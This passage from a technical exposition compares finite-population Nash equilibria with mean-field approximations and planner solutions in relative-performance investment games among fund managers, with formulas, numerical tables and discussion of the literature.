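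Raising π by 1 raises the score's expected growth by (1 − θ/n)μ and its exposure to B by (1 − θ/n)σ. At the best holding, the extra growth equals the extra charge for risk. One factor of 1 − θ/n cancels, which leaves

δμ = (1 − θ/n) ν²π + σ(σπ − θC),

and therefore

π = (δμ + θσC) / (σ² + ν²(1 − θ/n)).

This is the mean-field best response with ν² multiplied by 1 − θ/n. The common noise doesn't need this correction, because C already includes the manager's own holding.

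Multiplying by σ and averaging over the n managers gives C = φₙ/(1 − ψₙ), where φₙ and ψₙ are the earlier constants φ and ψ with the corrected denominator and an average over the actual managers. As before, there is exactly one constant equilibrium if ψₙ < 1 and none if ψₙ = 1. With at least two managers, ψₙ = 1 only if they all have θ = 1 and no own noise.

For identical managers, the equilibrium holding is

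π = δμ / ((1 − θ)σ² + ν²(1 − θ/n)).

The table applies this to the base case with θ = 0.5. The last column shows what one manager could gain by deviating if everyone else used the mean-field holding of $1.333 million. Both money columns give certainty equivalents for a one-year game, excluding starting wealth.

| Managers | Equilibrium holding ($ million) | Value of the equilibrium to each | Gain from deviating from the mean-field holding |
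|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.600 | $19,200 | $1,111 |
| 10 | 1.379 | $10,464 | $44 |
| 100 | 1.338 | $9,038 | $0.44 |
| Infinitely many | 1.333 | $8,889 | 0 |

The gain from deviating is (θν²q/n)² / (2δ(σ² + ν²)), where q is the mean-field holding. In this example it equals $4,444/n². The gain is of order 1/n² because the mean-field holding differs from the best response by an amount of order 1/n, and the loss from a small error is proportional to its square. Ten managers who used the mean-field formula would therefore have almost no reason to change their holdings, although the formula understates the value of the game by about 15 per cent. The game is worth more in a small population because a manager's own noise also moves the benchmark, so part of that noise cancels.

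In a mixed population, the finite equilibrium approaches the mean-field one if φₙ and ψₙ converge to φ and ψ, with ψ < 1. The rate of convergence depends on how the managers are selected. Suppose 100 managers are drawn at random from a population in which half have δ = 0.5 and half have δ = 1.5. The average δ in the sample typically differs from 1 by 0.05, which changes each manager's hedge by about $17,000. Including managers in their own average changes a holding by only about $4,500 at δ = 1. The sampling error shrinks like 1/√n, more slowly than the effect of including managers in their own average, so its relative importance increases with n.

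The power-utility game with the geometric average works the same way, except that the factor on ν² is 1 + (δ − 1)θ/n. For δ = 2 and θ = 0.5, the share is 1.455 with two managers, 1.569 with ten and 1.6 in the limit. For δ = 0.5, it is 0.615, 0.580 and 0.571. The limit overstates the share for bold managers and understates it for cautious ones, because a manager who is part of the average has an exponent closer to zero on their own wealth, and so behaves more like a log investor.

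### Averages that leave the agent out

Many papers compare each manager with the others only. Lacker and Zariphopoulou show that this is the same game with different parameters. If X̄′ is the average wealth of the other n − 1 managers, then

−exp(−(X − θX̄)/δ) = −exp(−(X − θ′X̄′)/δ′),

with

θ′ = θ(n − 1)/(n − θ) and δ′ = δ/(1 − θ/n).

The inverse map is θ = nθ′/(n − 1 + θ′) and δ = δ′(n − 1)/(n − 1 + θ′). Two managers with δ = 1 and θ = 0.5 who are judged against the average over all behave like managers with a higher risk tolerance, δ′ = 1.33, and a weaker competitive motive, θ′ = 0.33, who are judged against the average over the others.

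Bäuerle and Göll use a third convention, in which they add up the others' wealth but divide by n. This is equivalent to averaging over the others with weight θ(n − 1)/n. The next table shows the base-case holding under each convention, in millions of dollars, when δ = 1 and θ = 0.5.

| Managers | Average over all | Average over the others | Others' total divided by n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.600 | 1.333 | 1.143 |
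| 10 | 1.379 | 1.333 | 1.290 |
| 100 | 1.338 | 1.333 | 1.329 |

For identical managers who are each compared only with the average of the others, the mean-field holding is exact for every n. Under the other two conventions, the error comes entirely from how the average is taken, so a study of ten funds has to state which average it uses.

The convention matters even more when competition is strong. Suppose everyone trades the shared stock with μ/σ² = 2 and δ = 1. At θ = 0.99, the mean-field holding is $200 million, but a hundred managers under the convention of Bäuerle and Göll hold only about $100 million each, because their effective weight is 0.9801. At θ = 1, the game under this convention has a unique equilibrium for every finite n, in which each manager holds $2n million, but the mean-field game has none. If the average is instead taken over all managers, the game with θ = 1 has no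 constant equilibrium for any n.

Agents may also give different weights to different rivals. In *A Deep Learning Method for Optimal Investment Under Relative Performance Criteria* (2024), each agent's benchmark is an average of the others' wealth, weighted by a network. The limiting game has a continuum of agents and replaces the network with a graphon, a function that gives the weight between any two of them. If the finite games have equilibria, each agent's control converges to the corresponding control in a graphon equilibrium, at least along a subsequence of population sizes.

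### General utilities in one stock

Souganidis and Zariphopoulou compare the two games for any admissible utility function, a linear benchmark with θ < 1 and one shared stock. Each manager is judged against the average of the other N − 1. Let x̂ᵢ be the others' average wealth from the point of view of manager i. In the finite game, the manager's best expected payoff is

v(xᵢ − θx̂ᵢ, t),

where v is the best payoff without competition. This is exactly the mean-field payoff with the others' actual wealth as the population. The two agree because a manager can buy the benchmark at a price of θx̂ᵢ whatever the others hold.

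The holdings differ slightly. Write rⱼ for manager j's risk tolerance at wealth xⱼ − θx̂ⱼ. The equilibrium holding in the finite game is

πᵢ = (μ/σ²) [ (N − 1) rᵢ + θ/(1 − θ) × (r₁ + … + r_N) ] / (N − 1 + θ).

The mean-field formula instead subtracts manager i's benchmark from every manager's wealth, although the other managers have slightly different benchmarks. This causes an error of order 1/(N − 1), as stated in the paper's introduction, but the printed bound omits this factor.

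In the SAHARA example, half of the managers start with $2 million and half with $10 million. With ten managers, the poorer ones hold $12.50 million in equilibrium and the richer ones $23.24 million, while the mean-field formula gives $12.34 million and $22.58 million. With a hundred managers, the formula's errors are about $12,000 and $56,000. Under exponential utility with a common δ, risk tolerance doesn't depend on wealth, so the equilibrium and mean-field holdings are identical for every N.

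### General convergence theorems

For games without explicit solutions, convergence needs a separate proof. Jackson and Tangpi (2023), in *Quantitative convergence for displacement monotone mean field games with controlled volatility*, credit the first general results to Lacker and Markus Fischer, who showed that open-loop equilibria approach weak mean-field equilibria, at least along subsequences, even if the limiting game has several equilibria. Cardaliaguet, Delarue, Lasry and Lions then obtained rates of convergence from smooth solutions of the master equation, using the Lasry-Lions condition. Lacker (2018), in *On the convergence of closed-loop Nash equilibria to the mean field game*, extended the Lacker and Fischer result, which gives no rates, to closed-loop equilibria.

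*Closed-loop convergence for mean field games with common noise* (Lacker and Le Flem, 2021) adds common noise and proves a converse. Every weak mean-field equilibrium is the limit of approximate equilibria of the finite games if agents can also react to a random signal they all see. In the euro game, this signal could work like a coin toss that tells all funds which outer path to expect. It remains open whether approximate equilibria based only on current states can converge to every weak equilibrium.

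Their theorems assume that controls lie in a bounded set, that agents don't influence the volatility and that every agent has its own noise. Investment games violate the first two assumptions, and games with one shared stock violate all three. An agent's own noise also keeps the others from observing its controls exactly. If they could, threats to punish anyone who deviated could support many equilibria in the finite game that the mean-field game doesn't capture. With a shared stock, a fund's gains reveal its holding, but punishment has no effect if the benchmark is linear, because a manager can copy whatever the others do and still obtain the payoff v.

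Jackson and Tangpi's convergence theorem is the first to allow agents to control their exposure to the common noise. It compares each agent's state in the finite game with its mean-field counterpart, driven by the same shocks. Under displacement monotonicity and related conditions, the average squared difference is at most a constant divided by N, so the typical difference is at most of order 1/√N. A fund manager's wealth equation fits this framework, but the payoff doesn't. For such dynamics, the theorem requires a running cost that penalizes extreme controls and a displacement monotone final cost, and the exponential game has neither. The game's explicit solution nevertheless converges faster than the theorem's bound. When managers are identical, their holdings and wealth differ from the mean-field values by order 1/N, because no manager reacts to the random movements of the average.

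Jackson and Mészáros (2025), in *Quantitative convergence for displacement monotone Mean Field Games of Controls*, prove convergence rates for open-loop and closed-loop equilibria when agents also respond to each other's controls. Both papers rely on monotonicity conditions. When there are several mean-field equilibria, Cecchin and Dianetti say it is largely open which ones are informative about finite games. They report a conjecture that the limits of finite-game equilibria always solve an associated optimisation problem, as the minima of Φ do in the euro game. Earlier work had confirmed it only in two one-dimensional examples.

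### Small populations with very different members

The mean-field formula is least reliable when a few managers differ greatly from the rest. An example is a group of three managers with the base-case assets and θ = 0.5, one bold (δ = 10) and two cautious (δ = 0.5).

| Holding in $ million | Bold manager | Each cautious manager |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-field formula with this mix of types | 11.22 | 1.72 |
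| Equilibrium, average over all | 12.41 | 2.05 |
| Equilibrium, average over the others | 10.52 | 2.07 |

In the last row, the bold manager competes with two small investors and hardly needs a hedge, but the mean-field formula uses a benchmark that consists mostly of the manager's own position.

The mean-field approximation can miss a substantial loss even in a large population if one member stays large relative to the total. Suppose 99 managers have δ = 1 and one has δ = 100. The mean-field formula gives the ordinary managers a holding of $1.663 million, close to the equilibrium value of $1.670 million when the average includes every manager. But the big manager holds $101 million of an asset with its own noise, which causes a large part of the average's movements. The others can't hedge this noise, which is as bad for each of them as losing about $5,100 a year. The mean-field model leaves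 this loss out because every manager's own noise disappears from the average in that model.

The exact finite-game formulas of Lacker and Zariphopoulou or Bäuerle and Göll, which allow managers to differ in risk tolerance and competition weight, are therefore better for small populations. *Competition among Portfolio Managers and Asset Specialization* studies two risk-averse managers who each trade one of two imperfectly correlated stocks. It finds that there is always exactly one pure-strategy equilibrium, and gives the portfolios explicitly.

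Such formulas don't always make it easy to predict what happens when the population changes. In *Robust Nash Equilibria in Competitive Investment and Consumption Games with Relative Performance*, changing the make-up of a group that trades the same asset can raise an investor's holding, because the investor wants to keep up with the benchmark, or lower it, because the change in common risk calls for more hedging.

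## Equilibrium compared with a coordinated choice

The agents in a Nash equilibrium might all gain by changing together. One way to measure that possible gain is to compare the equilibrium with the choice of a planner who picks one strategy for everybody. The planner can't take the population average as given, because the common strategy changes it. Mathematicians call the planner's problem mean-field control, or control of McKean-Vlasov dynamics.

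### Matching the average before or after optimising

Carmona, Delarue and Lachapelle (2012) explain in *Control of McKean-Vlasov Dynamics versus Mean Field Games* that the game and the planner's problem involve the same steps in a different order. In the game, each agent optimises against a fixed population average, which must then match the average that the agents' strategies produce. The planner first requires the average to match the strategy, then optimises under that requirement.

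With finitely many agents, a list of controls is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can do better by changing only its own control. *An Overview of Some Extensions of Mean Field Games beyond Perfect Homogeneity* (2025) defines a social optimum as a list of controls that is at least as good for the population as every other list, including those in which all agents change their controls at once. Under suitable conditions, the solution of the mean-field control problem is nearly optimal for a large finite population that cooperates.

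The difference shows up as one extra term in the first-order condition. In the euro game, for a manager who takes the average m as given, one more euro in the final position X(T) adds the cost

Y(T) = c(X(T) − θm).

For the planner, it adds

Y(T) = c(X(T) − θm) − θc E[X(T) − θm], with m = E[X(T)].

The new term is the effect on the other funds. One more euro in one fund raises every fund's target slightly, which helps funds that are above their target. Carmona and colleagues give the corresponding term for general costs that depend on population averages.

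Under the planner's condition, the final average is m₀/(1 + cT(1−θ)²), compared with m₀/(1 + cT(1−θ)) in equilibrium. For m₀ = 10, c = T = 1 and θ = 0.5, the planner's average is 8 and the equilibrium average is 6.67. Excluding the cost of noise, which is the same in both cases, each manager's cost is 10 under the plan and 11.1 in equilibrium. Managers who act alone sell too many euros because each sale lowers the target the others are trying to reach.

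The planner's problem also has a solution where the game has none. At θ = 2, the average the managers expect can never match the average their choices produce, but the planner minimises a quadratic function and gets an average of 5.

Carmona, Graves and Tan (2018), in *Price of Anarchy for Mean Field Games*, measure the inefficiency by dividing the cost of the worst equilibrium by the planner's cost, a ratio first used to study traffic routing. In the euro example it is 1.11. The ratio can mislead, because it rises towards 2 as θ approaches 1 even though both costs shrink to zero. At θ = 1 the two solutions coincide, since neither the planner nor the managers want to move the average from 10.

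### The planner's holding under exponential utility

In *Mean field and n-agent games for optimal investment under relative performance criteria*, identical fund managers with exponential utility and the score X − θX̄ each hold δμ/((1−θ)σ² + ν²) in equilibrium. The planner's holding and the values below are calculated directly from the same model and are not published results.

If every manager holds π, the average fund gains the same expected profit and has the same exposure to the common noise as each individual fund. The score therefore grows at the rate (1−θ)μπ, and its variance grows at the rate

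(1−θ)²σ²π² + ν²π².

The two first-order conditions are

- for one manager, when the others hold q: δμ = σ²(π − θq) + ν²π;
- for the planner: (1−θ)δμ = (1−θ)²σ²π + ν²π.

The planner's holding is therefore

π = δ(1−θ)μ / ((1−θ)²σ² + ν²).

In the base case with θ = 0.5, the planner's holding is $0.8 million, the Merton portfolio is $1 million and the equilibrium holding is $1.333 million. If all managers choose the same holding, the yearly gain in score is worth as much to each of them as a guaranteed $16,000 at the planner's holding, $15,000 at the Merton portfolio and $8,889 at the equilibrium holding. Any common holding between $0.267 million and $1.333 million would leave every manager better off than in equilibrium.

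An agreement to hold $0.8 million would not last without enforcement. If the others kept to it, one manager's best response would be to hold $1.2 million, which would raise the value of that manager's score from $16,000 to $22,400. A charge on risky holdings of 3.2 per cent a year, with the proceeds shared equally among the managers, would remove this incentive and make $0.8 million the equilibrium holding.

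The charge equals the harm that a larger holding does to the other managers. If all other managers hold slightly more, a manager loses θμ of expected score per extra dollar, but the benchmark offsets more of the manager's market risk. The net loss per extra dollar is θν²π/δ, or 2.7 cents a year, at the equilibrium and 3.2 cents a year at the planner's holding.

The next table gives the holdings in millions of dollars and the yearly values for other competition weights in the base case.

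| θ | Equilibrium holding | Value to each manager | Planner's holding | Value to each manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | $40,000 | 1.00 | $40,000 |
| 0.25 | 1.14 | $27,755 | 0.96 | $28,800 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | $8,889 | 0.80 | $16,000 |
| 0.75 | 1.60 | −$22,400 | 0.47 | $4,706 |
| 1 | 2.00 | −$80,000 | 0 | 0 |

Competition raises the equilibrium holding and lowers the planner's. Above θ = 0.59, the managers would all be better off if nobody invested than in equilibrium. At θ = 1, growth shared by all the funds doesn't affect the managers' payoffs, but each fund's own noise still does, so the planner keeps every fund out of the risky assets.

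Competition can make managers worse off even when it doesn't change their portfolios. Suppose that σ = 0, ν = 0.2 and θ = 0.5. Every manager then holds the Merton portfolio of $2 million, as they would without competition, and the equilibrium is worth nothing to them. The planner would choose $1 million for each manager, which is worth $20,000 to each.

These are the planner's best holdings among those that don't react to a manager's own luck. A manager who has done badly values an extra dollar more than the others, while every dollar anyone earns raises the benchmark for all. The planner would therefore let unlucky managers hold a little more than lucky ones. In the base case with θ = 0.5, this change is worth less than $100 a year to each manager.

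With power utility and the geometric average, the planner may want managers to take more risk than they do in equilibrium. In the base case with θ = 0.5, the best common share for managers with δ = 2 is 2.67, while the equilibrium share is 1.6. These managers already hold more than the log investor's share of 1, and beyond that share extra risk slows the growth of the geometric average, which helps everyone who is compared with it. For δ = 0.5, the planner's share is 0.44, which is lower than the equilibrium share of 0.57. With log utility the two shares are equal, because each manager's choice affects the others' scores in proportion to its effect on the manager's own score.

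### Why the two solutions agree in a shared market

Without own noise, the planner's holding simplifies to δμ/((1−θ)σ²), which is also the equilibrium holding. Identical managers who hold the same amount of the same stock see the same change in wealth, so each manager's score changes by 1−θ times that amount. The planner optimizes this scaled-down gain by dividing the Merton portfolio by 1−θ.

Each manager can hedge, at no extra cost, whatever the others buy. The managers therefore can't hurt each other, and they reach the same holding on their own as they would by coordinating. Bäuerle and Göll conclude from their no-arbitrage argument that social and individual optimal strategies coincide whenever all managers trade in one market. The equilibrium also gives every manager the highest expected utility that any joint trading plan could provide.

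Göll (2023), in *Expected Utility Maximization for Competitive Agents*, works out the cooperative solution separately for n investors with different utility functions. A list of final wealths is Pareto optimal if no other attainable list makes one investor better off without making another worse off. Her method, which adapts work by Branger and colleagues on investors who don't compete, has three steps:

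1. For each possible total wealth, divide it among the investors so as to maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. The maximum defines a utility function for the group.
2. Find the best final total wealth for this group utility, as if the group were a single investor.
3. Choose the weights so that each investor's part costs exactly what that investor had at the start, and nobody subsidises anyone else.

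The resulting final wealths are the same as in the Nash equilibrium. Göll's proof requires a single set of market prices for all possible outcomes, which managers with their own assets don't have. In the base case, managers do have their own assets, and the equilibrium is not Pareto optimal because everyone prefers a common holding of $0.8 million.

Cardaliaguet and Rainer (2018), in *On the (in)efficiency of MFG equilibria*, find a similar condition in games where agents choose the drift of their state and the noise is fixed. An equilibrium can match the planner's result only if moving one agent to a different state leaves the average cost of the others unchanged, which is rarely the case. For example, if everyone pays the same congestion charge, which depends on the population's distribution, no agent has a reason to reduce it, although a planner would. Efficiency from every starting distribution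 is then possible only if the charge is constant. They also bound the gap between the equilibrium and planner's costs from below in terms of the size of this effect on others, and from above under additional convexity assumptions. Their theorems don't cover investment games, but the corresponding effect there, θν²π/δ, is also zero exactly when managers don't compete or have no noise of their own.

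### A control problem with the game's solution

*Optimal portfolio selection of many players under relative performance criteria* (2022) aims to solve a mean-field control problem for managers whose market parameters are random. It takes the infinite-population limit before optimising, as a planner would. Yet for identical managers with constant parameters, its formula gives the equilibrium holding of $1.333 million in the base case, not the planner's $0.8 million.

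The manager's expected change in utility contains the average exposure E[πσ], which changes when everyone changes π. As in the game, the proof holds this average fixed while finding the best π, then sets it equal to the average exposure that this π produces.

The paper's definition uses forward utilities, so a factor that changes over time must keep expected utility from rising under any strategy, given the population average that strategy produces. In the base case, the right factor for the equilibrium offsets a gain worth $8,889 a year. If everyone held $0.8 million, the gain would be $16,000 a year and expected utility would rise, which violates the definition. The formula is therefore best read as an extension of the equilibrium to random parameters.

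### Should a planner count the wish to win?

So far, the planner has counted the managers' wish to outdo each other as part of their welfare. This is questionable because, at θ = 1, it leads the planner to give up all investment profits, since nobody gets ahead when everyone earns them. Clients, whose money is at stake, would be unlikely to agree to this.

Göll gives two interpretations of a Pareto optimum for competing investors. The investors may be pursuing their common good, which she considers less natural for competitors than a Nash equilibrium. Alternatively, a central manager may be running the portfolios of clients who compete, in which case the manager's job includes respecting their competitive wishes. If the competitors are fund managers and the clients care only about their own money, absolute wealth is the better standard.

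If θ is zero in the evaluation but unchanged in the managers' behaviour, a common holding π is worth μπ − (σ² + ν²)π²/(2δ) a year. In the base case, that value is $40,000 for the Merton portfolio, $38,400 for the earlier planner's $0.8 million and $35,556 for the equilibrium under competition with θ = 0.5. The Merton portfolio is now the best choice. The equilibrium is still the worst of the three, but its loss compared with the best choice is $4,444 instead of $7,111.

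The choice between judging managers by their scores and by their absolute wealth matters much more in a shared market. With ν = 0, no joint plan could improve anyone's score, but the equilibrium can be much worse than the Merton portfolio in terms of absolute wealth. At θ = 0.5, each manager holds $4 million, which is worth nothing by that measure, while the Merton portfolio of $2 million is worth $80,000. At θ = 0.9, each manager holds $20 million, which is as bad as a certain loss of $6.4 million a year, although the scores are still worth $80,000.

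The comparison by absolute wealth uses the managers' risk tolerance, which may differ from their clients'. A client with δ = 1.333 would choose the base-case equilibrium holding of $1.333 million. For such a client, the Merton portfolio and the planner's holding are both too small, and competition corrects the caution of a manager with δ = 1.
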